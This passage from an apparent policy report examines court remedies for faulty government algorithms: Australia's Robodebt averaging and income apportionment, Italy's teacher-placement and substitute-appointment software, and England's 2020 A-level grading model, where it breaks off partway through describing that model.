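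Victoria Legal Aid also represented Deanna Amato, a 33-year-old local government employee. According to The Conversation, Amato learned of her alleged debt in January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. Centrelink claimed that it had overpaid her A$2,754 in student benefits in 2012. It had sent its letters to an old address.

The government conceded shortly before trial, and on 27 November 2019 Justice Jennifer Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to, including a declaration that the demand for payment was invalid. iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt's defective algorithm* quotes the central point, that Centrelink "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" for the sum it had demanded. An average was not evidence of what Amato had earned in the relevant fortnights, and she did not have to prove that she owed nothing.

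The court made the order by consent, though some reports, including iTnews', treated it as a finding that the judge had reached after weighing the dispute. Its operative part concerned only Amato's debt. It did not forbid the government to average other people's income or require it to refund them. But the reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone, and the government could hardly dispute it in the next case after conceding it in Amato's.

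On 19 November, eight days before the order, the department had already told staff in an internal email to stop asserting debts based on averaged earnings. The program had continued through three years of criticism from lawyers, welfare groups and tribunal members, and it stopped just before a trial the government expected to lose. That timing makes the lawsuit the most likely immediate cause of the change, although the government had also just obtained outside legal advice and lawyers were preparing a class action.

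Ministers were slower to accept what they had conceded. Stuart Robert, the minister responsible, called the change a "refinement" that affected a "small cohort", and spoke of continuing to use averages as a reason to contact people about discrepancies. Centrelink's first call-centre script still invited people to collect payslips for a reassessment.

### The refunds and the first class action

In 2020 the government withdrew about A$1.76 billion in debts based on averaging and promised to refund the roughly A$751 million it had already collected. No court had ordered this, but the Amato concession had removed the government's defence, and a class action on behalf of some 648,000 people was seeking the money back. The group was larger than Carney's figure of 526,000, partly because it included people who had received the letters but whose debts were not based on averaging.

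Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for more than A$14,000, led the class action. The group claimed unjust enrichment, arguing that the government had taken money it had no right to and had to give it back. It also claimed negligence and sought damages for financial loss, stress, anxiety and stigma.

The parties settled in 2020 without a trial, and Justice Bernard Murphy approved the terms on 11 June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre sets out what the government had to do:

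- consent to declarations that its decisions were invalid where they relied solely on averaged tax data, with no other evidence that the person had a constant fortnightly income
- not raise, demand or recover invalid debts from the group members concerned
- pay A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds and cancellations.

The A$112 million was for interest, and each eligible person's share depended on the size of the debt and how long they had been without the money. Nobody received damages for distress, and almost a third of the group got no payment, which the judge, Murphy, said was troubling. He allowed 680 people who had objected to leave the class late and keep their right to sue, and approved the settlement as fair.

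The government had now admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for demanding or keeping money based on averages, but it had not admitted that it owed recipients a duty of care. Murphy thought the negligence claim was weak, because the legislation already let people have decisions reviewed and earlier cases offered little support for such a duty. But this was an estimate of the claim's prospects, which a judge has to make when assessing a settlement. No court has decided whether an agency that runs such a program can be liable in negligence to the people it harms.

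No one established in court what ministers and officials had known. Murphy called Robodebt a "shameful chapter" and said its flaw should have been obvious to the people in charge, but the material then before the court contained little evidence that they actually knew averaging was unreliable.

### How new evidence reopened the settlement

The Royal Commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses and documents, published its report in July 2023. Led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, it obtained internal records that the class action's lawyers had never seen, and heard evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigations into the scheme. The group had settled the class action before much of the evidence about the government's conduct was available to it.

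In September 2024 Nathan Knox and David Mandell, two members of the original class, asked the Federal Court for permission to appeal out of time against the 2021 approval of the settlement. According to the court's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, they argued that the settlement no longer looked fair and reasonable in light of the evidence given to the Royal Commission. The lawyers did not have that evidence in 2021 because it was not relevant to the claims they were making then. If the court set the settlement aside, the class could bring new claims.

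The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called this "the just and fair thing to do" and blamed the scheme on the previous government. Labor had replaced that government in 2022 and set up the Royal Commission, so the second settlement was partly due to the change of government as well as the lawsuit.

Justice Jonathan Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. The government again admitted no liability. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports that about 125,000 people had registered. She describes the earlier settlement as "successfully appealed", but no court decided the appeal or whether Knox and Mandell could bring it so late. It therefore remains uncertain when new evidence can undo an approved class settlement.

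The package is worth up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the scheme. The compensation fund also has to cover a commission for the company that financed the case. The applicants proposed A$71.25 million for the company and a total of A$200,000 for the eight lead applicants, which would leave A$403.55 million. Divided equally among 125,000 people, that would be about A$3,200 each, but the shares will vary widely.

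Claimants choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The notice proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people from whom the government had taken money under a false debt. Others would get A$350 to A$1,000 if they could show that the debt had caused them further loss. An individual assessment can lead to much more, including up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience resulting from a financial loss and up to A$50,000 for personal injury, such as a psychiatric illness. It also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a false debt contributed to the death. At least two young men died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices, and Beach thanked their mothers for their part in the case.

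According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual assessments in mid-2028. The people with the most serious injuries will therefore wait longest, some of them for more than a decade after the debt demand that harmed them. Registration closed in 2026, and anyone who neither registered nor opted out is bound by the settlement but receives nothing.

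### What changed after Robodebt

The government stopped averaging and has not brought it back. In 2025, Parliament passed a law validating another unlawful calculation. It could have legalised the old Robodebt debts too, but it expressly excluded every version of the scheme. The refunds and declarations therefore still stand after a change of government and new legislation.

The wider reforms are less complete. In their *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek say that the government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Some of them did not lead to legislation. The table combines Carney's account in a December 2025 lecture with Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (June 2026).

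| Reform | Position |
|---|---|
| Stop agencies from burying tribunal defeats | Law. Adverse first-tier rulings are public, and a new appeals panel can give more authoritative ones |
| Make officials assist the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government | Law since 2025, with wider access to agency records |
| A legal framework for automated decisions, including a clear path to review and algorithms open to independent experts | Consultation paper in November 2024, but no bill by December 2025 |
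| A body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Missing from the consultation paper |
| A six-year limit on pursuing old debts | Not restored by June 2026 |

The two recommendations that dealt directly with automated decisions had therefore not become law. The government has issued policies instead. Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, publishes a statement on its use of automation and AI. A policy for the whole government, updated in December 2025, requires agencies to name someone accountable for each use of AI and to assess its risks. Carney considers it unclear how the policy will be monitored and enforced. In the National AI Plan of the same month, the government dropped earlier proposals for separate AI legislation. Carney thinks this makes a law on automated government decisions less likely.

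The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. In June 2024, the NACC declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (The New Daily, 2024). It later reversed that decision and began an investigation in April 2025. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies the six as five officials and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister.

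On 11 March 2026, the NACC announced that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues from another department while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission that led to Robodebt. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during an investigation of the scheme in 2017. The NACC found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or the other three.

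Neither finding led to a prosecution. The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. It also made no recommendations, saying the government had already changed its budget process and its dealings with the Ombudsman.

The findings help explain why the scheme lasted so long. The Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, more than two years before the Amato order, but an official misled the investigation. An outside body can easily miss illegal conduct when it depends on the agency it is investigating for information.

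### The separate affair of income apportionment

While the Robodebt cases were ending, another unlawful calculation, called income apportionment, came to light. It was older than Robodebt and affected more people, but its errors were usually smaller. The department built it into its software in 2003 and used it until 2020.

The difficulty arose when a payslip covered days in two benefit fortnights. By law, income counted in the fortnight in which the person "first earned, derived or received" it. Payslips rarely showed which days someone had worked, so the department spread the pay evenly over the days in the pay period.

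The payslips of Matthew Chaplin, a student with a casual grocery store job, show how this worked. Chaplin earned A$473.55 for the week from Monday 4 to Sunday 10 August 2014. One benefit fortnight ended on the Wednesday of that week and the next began on the Thursday. Apportionment spreads the pay evenly at A$67.65 a day, which puts A$202.95 in the first fortnight and A$270.60 in the second. If Chaplin worked only at the weekend, all the money belonged in the second. The method could therefore make a benefit too high or too low.

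Robodebt spread a total from the tax office over months in which a person might have earned nothing, whereas apportionment moved real pay by a few days. When the department recalculated a sample of affected debts by another method, their total value fell by about 7%. But Rudge and O'Donovan cite the department's estimate that apportionment affected up to 1.7 million people and A$2.9 billion in debts between 2003 and 2020. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Chaplin, estimates up to three million people and A$4.4 billion over more than two decades. The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* gives a median affected debt of A$330 and calls the practice a "genuine misinterpretation of the law".

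The government conceded in 2023 that apportionment had been unlawful. It paused most of the affected debts and proposed to recalculate them. If nobody could tell when a person had earned income, it would count the income in the fortnight when the person received it. Chaplin's case tested this method. Chaplin had mistakenly reported after-tax pay instead of gross pay in 2014 and 2015, and in 2019 the department demanded A$911.98. The employer no longer had records of the days worked. Counting the pay when Chaplin received it cut the debt to A$806.16.

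Each tribunal or court that heard the case took a different view:

- In January 2024 a tribunal member held that apportionment was lawful after all but that the replacement was not. This contradicted the department's own concession, so the department appealed.
- The tribunal's second tier decided that Chaplin had earned each week's pay only on the Sunday, and arrived at A$806.16 by that route.
- In July 2025 the Full Federal Court held that casual workers earn their pay on the days they work. Two of its three judges allowed the date of receipt as a fallback. Justice Kennett dissented, reasoning that there was a single correct answer for each fortnight and that it could not change because records had gone missing. On this view, the department could not claim a debt that it was unable to establish.
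- On 17 June 2026 the High Court unanimously dismissed Chaplin's appeal. If officials knew that a person had received income but not when the person had earned it, they had to count it in the fortnight of receipt.

The High Court reasoned that the legislation required officials to take income into account, and that Parliament could not have meant them to ignore money they knew someone had received. Before the ruling, Rudge and O'Donovan warned that this approach would make recipients bear the consequences of missing records. Casual workers had no duty to record their shifts, and the department did not use its legal powers to demand the information at the time.

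The objection resembles the complaint about Robodebt, but the ruling does not make Robodebt's income averaging lawful. Chaplin had certainly received the money, and the only doubt was which of two fortnights it belonged to. Under Robodebt, the government had no evidence that the victims had any income in many of the fortnights concerned.

### How Parliament dealt with the old debts

Twenty days after the High Court agreed to hear Chaplin's appeal, and before it ruled, Australia's Parliament passed the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*. Under the Act, no past decision is invalid merely because officials used apportionment on income earned between July 1991 and early December 2020. This applies even where it removes rights that people already had, except for certain claims under judge-made law. The government can therefore keep the money it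 collected and pursue what remains unpaid.

The act also sets rules for officials deciding or reviewing cases that involve old income. They must use the fortnight in which the person earned the income, if they can identify it. If they can't but know the pay period, they must apportion the income across that period. They use the date of receipt only if neither method is possible. Where a payslip shows a pay period but no working days, the law now requires the calculation that the government had conceded was unlawful. The High Court's fallback therefore matters much less than the judgment alone would suggest.

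In return, Parliament created the Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme. After the High Court ruling, Michael Lye, the department's secretary, welcomed the court's acceptance of the department's interpretation and confirmed that the scheme offers one-off payments of up to A$600 for each eligible debt raised before 5 December 2025. People have to apply, and those who accept a payment release the government from further liability. The act also raised the small-debt waiver limit to A$250 and made other debts easier to waive. Carney puts the cost of the whole solution at A$286 million.

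The government argued for settling the matter by formula because the information needed to work out millions of past fortnights individually had never existed or was long gone. It rejected a general waiver of the debts as unfair to people with other kinds of debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the fairness argument weak because the error was entirely the government's. Rudge and O'Donovan object that the payments will not match individual losses because they reflect average differences in a sample.

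They also point to people whom the scheme may leave worse off. Prosecutors identified 159 people charged between May 2018 and May 2023 whose alleged debts involved apportionment, a count that excludes earlier cases. Incorrect calculations may have led to charges that prosecutors would not otherwise have brought, or to heavier sentences. The act has no procedure for reviewing these convictions, and someone who signs the release in return for A$600 might lose the chance to appeal.

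### Carney's argument about systemic remedies

Carney's lecture distinguishes individual grievances from faults in a system. Australia has improved its remedies for individuals, who can now go to a more open tribunal with better ways of spreading its rulings. Yet a faulty program comes to a tribunal's attention only if enough people apply, and automation can produce errors much faster than people can challenge them. The tribunal also cannot review many automated steps, such as a score or warning that pushes someone towards a penalty, because it can review only completed decisions.

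In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that officials were unlawfully running the Targeted Compliance Framework, which suspends or cuts the benefits of jobseekers who miss their obligations. Parliament had replaced an automatic penalty with one that required a judgment about the person's circumstances, but nobody had reprogrammed the software to match. Another fault, in how the system counted the 28 days people had to reconnect with their employment service, put an estimated 310,000 people at risk of losing their benefits. The consultancy Deloitte could not confirm that any part of the system complied with the law. These problems came to light two years after the Royal Commission had reported. The program and the error were different from Robodebt's, but the department responsible had again failed to notice that its software departed from the statute.

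In their joint statement, the ministers say the government has acted on the Royal Commission's findings across the public service. The NACC also thought the changes sufficient, but it considered only the kind of deception it had found, which better rules on cabinet submissions and the Ombudsman's access to records might well prevent. Neither response answers Carney's point about programs that go wrong without anybody lying.

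The class actions offer a better counter-argument, because they dealt with hundreds of thousands of debts at once. The Human Rights Law Centre described the 2021 settlement as a sign of real access to justice and an effective class action system, even though many in the group got nothing. Carney had earlier conceded part of this, writing in the book chapter *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) that judicial review and class actions had ultimately brought Robodebt "to heel". But they did so after four years of false debts, and the 2021 settlement turned out to rest on incomplete evidence. A class action can compensate people for a faulty program, but the audit body that the Royal Commission wanted might have found the fault before any letters were sent.

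The dispute over apportionment provides some evidence that the new tribunal arrangements work. After the second-tier ruling in Chaplin's case, the department announced that it would keep to its own reading of the law. In December 2024 the tribunal's president issued a formal notice of a systemic issue, the first of its kind that year, asking the department to explain its position. Under Robodebt, a similar disagreement had stayed hidden in unpublished decisions. This time the department stated its position openly while a court considered the question, and the High Court eventually agreed with the department.

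## Italy's software for placing teachers

In 2015 and 2016, Italy's education ministry used software to decide where newly hired teachers would work. It sent some of them hundreds of kilometres from home, while colleagues with lower scores got the local posts they had asked for. Administrative courts ordered the ministry to hand over source code and to find better posts for some of the teachers who sued. In 2019 they set out general conditions for the use of algorithms by public bodies. The judges did not object to automatic placement as such, whereas Robodebt's averaging would have been unlawful even if officials had done it by hand. The ministry continued to automate, and a later program for substitute teachers also passed over higher-ranked candidates until the ministry changed the rule in 2026.

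### The 2015 hiring plan and the 2016 transfer round

Law 107 of 2015, known as the "good school" law, authorised the ministry to give permanent jobs to teachers on ranked lists. After the ordinary appointments, the ministry hired in phases. Phase B filled the remaining vacancies in the regular staffing plan, and Phase C filled additional posts meant to widen what schools could offer and to cover short absences. Teachers applied once for both phases.

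Each teacher ranked all the provinces of Italy in order of preference. Those qualified to teach pupils with disabilities also said whether they preferred such posts or ordinary ones. The law required the ministry to go through the provinces in the teacher's order and, within each province, through the types of post. The task needed no machine learning, and *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration* (Galetta and Pinotti, 2023) classifies the software as an expert system, which applies if/then rules that people have written in advance.

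In phase B, the ministry offered some upper-secondary teachers on the Bari list jobs in lower-secondary schools, in distant provinces and in subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, in phase C, teachers ranked below them got permanent posts in their home province and their own subject. The order of the phases may partly explain this. The higher-ranked teachers received their offers before the additional local posts were available, so even a program without errors could have produced an unfair result.

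The 2016 transfer round was broader. Teachers hired from the old lists in phases B and C had to take part to get a definitive post, which could be anywhere in the country. Teachers hired in earlier years could move if they wished, and had priority. An April 2016 collective agreement divided the round into four phases and required the compulsory participants to list every territorial area in Italy. If a teacher left provinces out, the system completed the list, starting from the province of the first choice. Teachers who did not apply were transferred anyway, with a score of zero.

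The agreement was unclear about whether a teacher's score or order of preference came first. Suppose one area in Bari has a single place left. Anna has 60 points and lists the area second, but her first choice is full. Bruno has 40 points and lists it first. If the score comes first, the program goes through Anna's whole list before it reaches Bruno, so she gets the place. If preference comes first, Bruno gets it because he ranked the area higher. A labour court in Trani, in Puglia, later held that the score had to come first. Nobody could argue the point, however, until they knew which rule the programmers had used.

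### Access to the source code

The teachers' union Gilda-Unams asked the ministry for the algorithm behind the 2016 transfers. In September 2016 officials gave the union a memorandum from HPE Services, which had developed the software. The first five pages summarised the rules, and the rest described in ordinary Italian how the program prepared the data, assigned areas and schools, and released the results. The union wanted the source code, but the ministry refused, arguing that code was not an administrative document and that copyright protected it.

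The regional administrative court for Lazio annulled the refusal and ordered the ministry to give the union a copy of the source code within 30 days (TAR Lazio, 2017, judgment no. 3769, published on 22 March 2017).

TAR Lazio reasoned that the software alone determined each teacher's post, replacing the steps an official would otherwise have taken, so the law on access to administrative documents applied to it. The memorandum made the procedure understandable to an ordinary citizen, but it came from one side of the dispute, and only the code could reveal a programming error. The court also held that copyright protects the author's economic interests and does not prevent someone with a legal interest in a document from reading and copying it. The union could use the code only to defend its members.

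The ministry handed over code, and the union hired four engineers to examine it. Molise Tabloid published the union's account of their findings. The program for the first phase was in COBOL, a language dating from around 1960, and the programs for the other three phases were in C. The engineers thought the software was far too long and convoluted for such a simple task. Some lines of code were missing, along with files the code referred to and documentation for the database it used. The engineers could not tell whether the ministry or the supplier had prepared the input data. They concluded that these gaps ruled out a full check of how the software had moved teachers around the country.

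These experts acted for one side, and clumsy code can still give correct answers. The union's account does not link any teacher's posting to a specific instruction in the code. The gaps in the disclosed material are more serious. If lines were missing, the ministry did not fully comply with the order. Whether it also had to provide the database documentation is less clear, because the judges had ordered it to disclose only the source code. But an expert also needs the input data and technical specifications to reconstruct a placement. Claimants who ask only for code, as campaigners in Spain later did over an electricity discount, may win and still be unable to repeat the calculation.

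### New posts for the Bari teachers

The teachers on the Bari list wanted different jobs. They sued in January 2016 and lost in the Lazio court that December. They appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. On 4 August 2017, in an interim order, the Council told the ministry to reconsider their posts "with precision and rigour" and without relying on the software. Officials had to offer them available local posts that better matched their experience and requests, in order of ranking.

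The ministry's office in Puglia corrected the postings by a decree of 30 August 2018, almost 13 months after the order. The teachers worked in upper-secondary schools the following school year.

The Council of State (Consiglio di Stato) issued its final judgment, no. 2270, on 8 April 2019. The judges allowed the appeal, upheld the original claim and ordered the ministry to pay €6,000 in costs. They explained in their reasoning that this confirmed the posts the teachers had received in 2018. The remedy worked for these claimants because the ministry complied with the interim order, though slowly, and the judgment made the result permanent.

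The judges also took the 2018 decree as indirect confirmation that the first placements had been wrong. That is weak evidence, since a vacancy in Puglia in 2018 does not prove there was one in 2015. They had a stronger argument in the law, which required the ministry to follow each teacher's preferences. The results appeared to contradict that rule, and nobody could work out why from the algorithm.

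### The general principles of 2019

On 13 December 2019, the Consiglio di Stato (2019) decided a second case about the 2016 transfers, no. 8472, on the ministry's appeal. The Lazio court had ruled for a group of teachers hired in phase C, partly because the ministry had left the whole procedure to an unknown algorithm.

Italian lawyers know no. 8472 for its general principles, but the operative part is short. The judges dismissed the ministry's appeal, left each side to pay its own costs and added the usual instruction that the authorities carry out the judgment. The lower court's ruling therefore stood. Officials had already carried it out to the claimants' satisfaction, so the ministry had nothing new to do. All the principles are in the reasoning:

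- **The rule must be knowable.** People have a right to know that an automated process is deciding about them, and to understand its logic. This covers who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, what priorities it applies and which data it uses. The authority must translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges can follow.
- **A person must be able to overrule the result.** The decision belongs to the authority with the legal power to make it. Someone there must be able to check the program's output and confirm or reject it.
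- **The algorithm must not discriminate.** The authority has to correct inaccurate data and guard against discriminatory effects, even if the algorithm is knowable and a person checks the result.

The first principle comes from judgment no. 2270, and judgment no. 8472 cited the GDPR in support of all three. The Council of State also rejected trade secrecy as a defence, reasoning that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency which that power requires.

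The judges effectively put the burden of proof on the ministry, which had assumed that whatever the program did was lawful. The ministry should have shown that it was lawful by explaining the instructions and how the software carried them out. The claimants in no. 2270 had pointed to specific breaches of the hiring law, but in no. 8472 it was enough that nobody could understand how the program had assigned the posts.

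Both judgments favour automation. In no. 2270, the Council of State wrote that authorities should be encouraged to use software for large, standardised procedures based on verifiable facts, because computers are faster and exclude the carelessness or malice of individual officials. It added that the constitutional duty of good administration calls for the sorting in such procedures to be done without human intervention. In the second judgment, the judges repeated most of this praise, dismissed comparisons with Orwell, and found no reason to keep software out of decisions that involve discretion.

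The two judgments partly conflict, because in April the judges treated the absence of a human as an advantage and in December they required one who could overrule the program. An official could satisfy both by letting the software sort the applications and checking the outcome afterwards. But the judges did not say how thorough the check must be, and in a nationwide transfer round nobody could review every placement closely.

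### Teachers outside the two cases

The 2019 judgments did not require the ministry to rerun the hiring plan or the transfer round. Other teachers had to bring their own cases, and the ministry had reasons not to make that easier.

In an undated letter to the union UIL Scuola, Maddalena Novelli, the ministry's director general for school staff, wrote that the ministry would correct a teacher's permanent post only after a final judgment in the teacher's favour, not after an interim order. Novelli accepted that this might leave some plainly wrong placements uncorrected, but said that correcting them earlier would probably encourage more lawsuits just before the next transfer round and would use up posts the ministry had promised to future applicants. According to the letter, the unions had agreed to the rule during negotiations but preferred the ministry to take responsibility for publishing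 it.

The second reason is partly convincing, because a post given to a successful claimant is no longer available to another teacher. But the policy made interim orders much less useful. The Bari claimants obtained new posts before their case ended, whereas a teacher covered by this policy could not have had a permanent post corrected at that stage.

The general principles did help some of these teachers. In November 2021, the labour court in Trani relied on the 2019 case law to rule for a woman whom the 2016 round had sent from Puglia to Friuli-Venezia Giulia, at the other end of the country. It ordered the ministry to move her to the area she wanted in Puglia, even if the schools there had no vacancy. La Nuova Procedura Civile's *Intelligenza artificiale ed onere probatorio, in materia di procedura di mobilità straordinaria* (2023) reproduces a later judgment from Bari, which contains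 much of the Trani judgment. The claimant in Bari was a law and economics teacher who had listed 12 areas in Calabria and received a post in Puglia. In May 2023, the judge adopted the Trani court's reasoning and ordered the ministry to assign him to his first choice or another area on his list.

In both cases the ministry lost partly because it could not show that the program had worked lawfully. The 2019 principles therefore helped teachers who had taken no part in the original litigation. But the Bari teacher sued in 2021 over a 2016 transfer and won almost seven years after that transfer round. Although the Trani court described the entire procedure as unlawful, its order moved only one teacher. The Bari judge considered how repetitive the issues had become when he set the legal costs.

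### From case law to legislation

When Galetta and Pinotti published their overview in early 2023, Italy had no general law on algorithmic decisions by public bodies. Later that year, the new public procurement code adopted the three principles almost as the Council of State had formulated them. Under Article 30, a company affected by an automated procurement decision has a right to know about the process and its logic, a person must be able to check or reject the result, and the authority must try to prevent discrimination. Public bodies must also make sure they can obtain the source code and documentation of the software they buy for these decisions. The engineers who examined the teacher transfer program had lacked some of its documentation.

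The code applies to public contracts, so it did not directly protect teachers. Law 132 of 2025, on artificial intelligence, is broader. Article 14 lets public bodies use AI to support their decisions, but they must make its operation knowable and its use traceable, and a human remains solely responsible for the decision. However, the law takes its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, which is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. The teacher-placement software, which gave rise to the principles, may therefore fall outside the law. For such programs, the 2019 case law remains the more important protection.

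### The software for substitute teachers

Italian schools also depend on substitute teachers, who work on contracts for a full year or until lessons end. The trade union Cub Scuola put their number at more than 170,000, according to Espansione TV's *Cub Scuola, assurdo l'algoritmo per entrate in ruolo e supplenze* (2023). Since 2020 the ministry has appointed them mainly from provincial rankings known as GPS. Under the first rules, candidates came to an appointment session, sent someone in their place or accepted a post online. Candidates who had not received an offer remained eligible for posts that opened later.

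A ministerial ordinance of May 2022 made the whole procedure automatic. Candidates now submitted a list of preferred schools in advance, and the software ran through the ranking in several rounds as vacancies appeared. Before the ordinance was issued, the national education council (CSPI), an advisory body, had pointed out that candidates would have to choose without knowing all the posts, many of which would be added after the first rounds (CSPI, 2022). If the only posts free when a candidate's turn came were ones the candidate had not listed, the system treated the candidate as having given up.

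In an invented example, Giulia is 20th in her province's ranking and lists schools A and B. When the software reaches her in the first round, the only posts left are at school C, so she gets nothing. The software continues down the ranking and gives the last post to the teacher in 60th place. A week later, someone turns down a job at school A. Giulia has a better score than anyone still waiting, but the software starts the second round at number 61 and gives the job to a teacher with a lower score. Giulia has lost her chance of an annual post from that ranking.

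Giulia could have protected herself by listing every school in the province, but then she might have had to accept one too far away. According to union minutes from July 2023 (Gilda Oristano, 2023), the ministry had ruled out both an earlier list of vacancies and appointments outside the algorithm. Ruling out such appointments is hard to reconcile with the requirement that an official be able to overrule the program.

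The main difficulty with the 2016 transfers had been secrecy. Here, anyone could read the ordinance and lawyers understood what the software did, but they disagreed about whether the ordinance allowed it.

### How the courts divided

In April 2023, the joint sections of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, sent disputes over the provincial rankings to the ordinary courts, which in practice meant local labour judges. These judges can refuse to apply an unlawful regulation in an individual case, but they cannot annul it for everyone. Different courts could now reach different rulings on the same program, which applied to thousands of candidates.

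Courts in Turin, Vasto and Catanzaro ruled for the teachers, while courts in Venice, Asti, Messina and Rome accepted the ministry's approach. The appeal court in Naples took a middle position. It thought the ministry had misread its own ordinance by treating the refusal of a school as the refusal of a job. In May 2024, after the Turin ruling, the ministry issued an ordinance with almost identical rules for the next two school years.

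The case that reached the Court of Cassation began in the province of Chieti. A teacher had received no post for 2022/23, although posts at schools on her list became free in a later round and went to people with lower scores. The Vasto court ruled in her favour, but the school year had ended by then and the court could no longer give her the job. It awarded damages instead, measured by the ranking points the job would have earned her.

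The ministry appealed, arguing that letting unsuccessful candidates back in would set off an endless chain of reassignments and paralyse the start of the school year (Serra 2026, *Sulle conseguenze della mancata indicazione dell'aspirante alla supplenza di una o più*). The appeal court in L'Aquila leaned towards the ministry's view. Before deciding the case, however, it asked the Court of Cassation to settle the point of law, because there were so many conflicting rulings.

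### What the Court of Cassation decided in 2026

The Corte di Cassazione (2026) ruled on 5 June 2026, in judgment no. 18156, that candidates who leave schools off their list give up only those schools. They remain eligible for the schools they listed if posts there become free in a later round, and the ministry must follow the ranking when it fills those posts.

The judges based this mainly on the text of the ordinance, which expressly limited the waiver to "preferences not expressed". The ministry had extended it to schools the candidate had asked for. The ministry also relied on a sentence reserving later vacancies for people ranked below the last candidate "dealt with", but the court held that someone who had received no post had not been dealt with.

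The Court of Cassation also rejected the ministry's argument about speed. It accepted that candidates should not be able to reopen the procedure because they regretted their choices. But a computer can easily find the highest-ranked person who asked for a newly available school, so automation weakened the case for passing that person over. The judges added that if the text had left no room for this interpretation, courts would have had to disregard the rule for conflicting with the statute on substitute teachers and the constitutional principle of selection by merit.

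In the operative part, the court stated the principle and sent the file back to L'Aquila. It did not order the ministry to change its software or compensate anyone. The English headline of Palumbo's *GPS*, a news report on the ruling, nevertheless says the court amended the algorithm.

In fact the ministry had changed the rule nearly four months earlier:

| Ordinance | School years covered | Could a candidate left without a post get a listed school in a later round? |
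|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 2020/21 and 2021/22 | Yes |
| May 2022 | 2022/23 and 2023/24 | No, as the ministry applied it |
| May 2024 | 2024/25 and 2025/26 | No, as the ministry applied it |
| February 2026 | 2026/27 and 2027/28 | Yes |

Under the 2026 ordinance, when a post becomes free, the system goes through the ranking again instead of continuing from the last person appointed, and gives priority to those who still have no job (UIL Scuola, 2026). The ministry sent a draft of the ordinance to the education council (CSPI) on 1 December 2025. In its *Parere sullo Schema di ordinanza del Ministro dell'istruzione e del merito* (2025), the council welcomed the change as a remedy for the unfair treatment of teachers who had not listed every available school.

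The 2026 judgment therefore did not cause the change. The earlier lawsuits may have contributed, since the draft came six weeks after the L'Aquila court referred the question and after the ministry had lost several cases. Objections from unions and the education council are another possible cause. They had little effect for more than three years, but the same was true of the first rulings against the ministry.

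The judgment still makes it harder for the ministry to return to the old interpretation. The court interpreted the 2022 ordinance and found the mechanism in the 2024 one practically the same, so teachers who lost posts in any of the four school years from 2022/23 to 2025/26 can use its reasoning in their claims. But the judgment set up no general scheme for redress, so each teacher has to go to court, as teachers in the 2016 transfer round had to. Because those school years are over, the most they can expect is compensation or a corrected score.

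## England's 2020 exam grades, withdrawn before any ruling

The government cancelled England's 2020 A-level exams because of the pandemic, and in August school leavers received grades from a statistical model instead. About two in five grades were lower than teachers had predicted, and the government withdrew the model's grades four days later. No court ruled on the model, and the people preparing to challenge it had only sent legal letters, so the case shows what the threat of a court remedy can add to other kinds of pressure.

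A levels are the main qualification for entering an English university. Ofqual, the exam regulator, advised the government to hold the exams with pupils sitting apart or, failing that, to delay them. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, instead cancelled the exams on 18 March 2020 and directed Ofqual to calculate grades without letting results rise much above the previous year's. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, gave this account to MPs (House of Commons Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020).

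### How the model calculated grades

For each subject, schools told Ofqual which grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. The predicted grades were generous, and accepting them would have raised the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Teachers said in interviews that they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, which would have been unfair to pupils with cautious teachers.

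Ofqual tested about a dozen ways of correcting for this. Its technical report, Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), describes the chosen model, which worked through each subject at each school in four steps:

1. It took the share of the school's pupils who had achieved each A-level grade or better over the previous three years.
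2. It adjusted these shares for the ability of the new group. Pupils take GCSE exams at 16, and national data showed how pupils with similar GCSE results had gone on to perform at A level. The model used these data to forecast results for the school's earlier pupils and for its 2020 pupils, then added the difference to the past results.
3. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
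4. It placed all pupils on an artificial mark scale and moved the national grade boundaries to bring each subject close to a national forecast.

The second step follows a short formula:

predicted share = past share + r × (forecast for 2020 pupils − forecast for earlier pupils)

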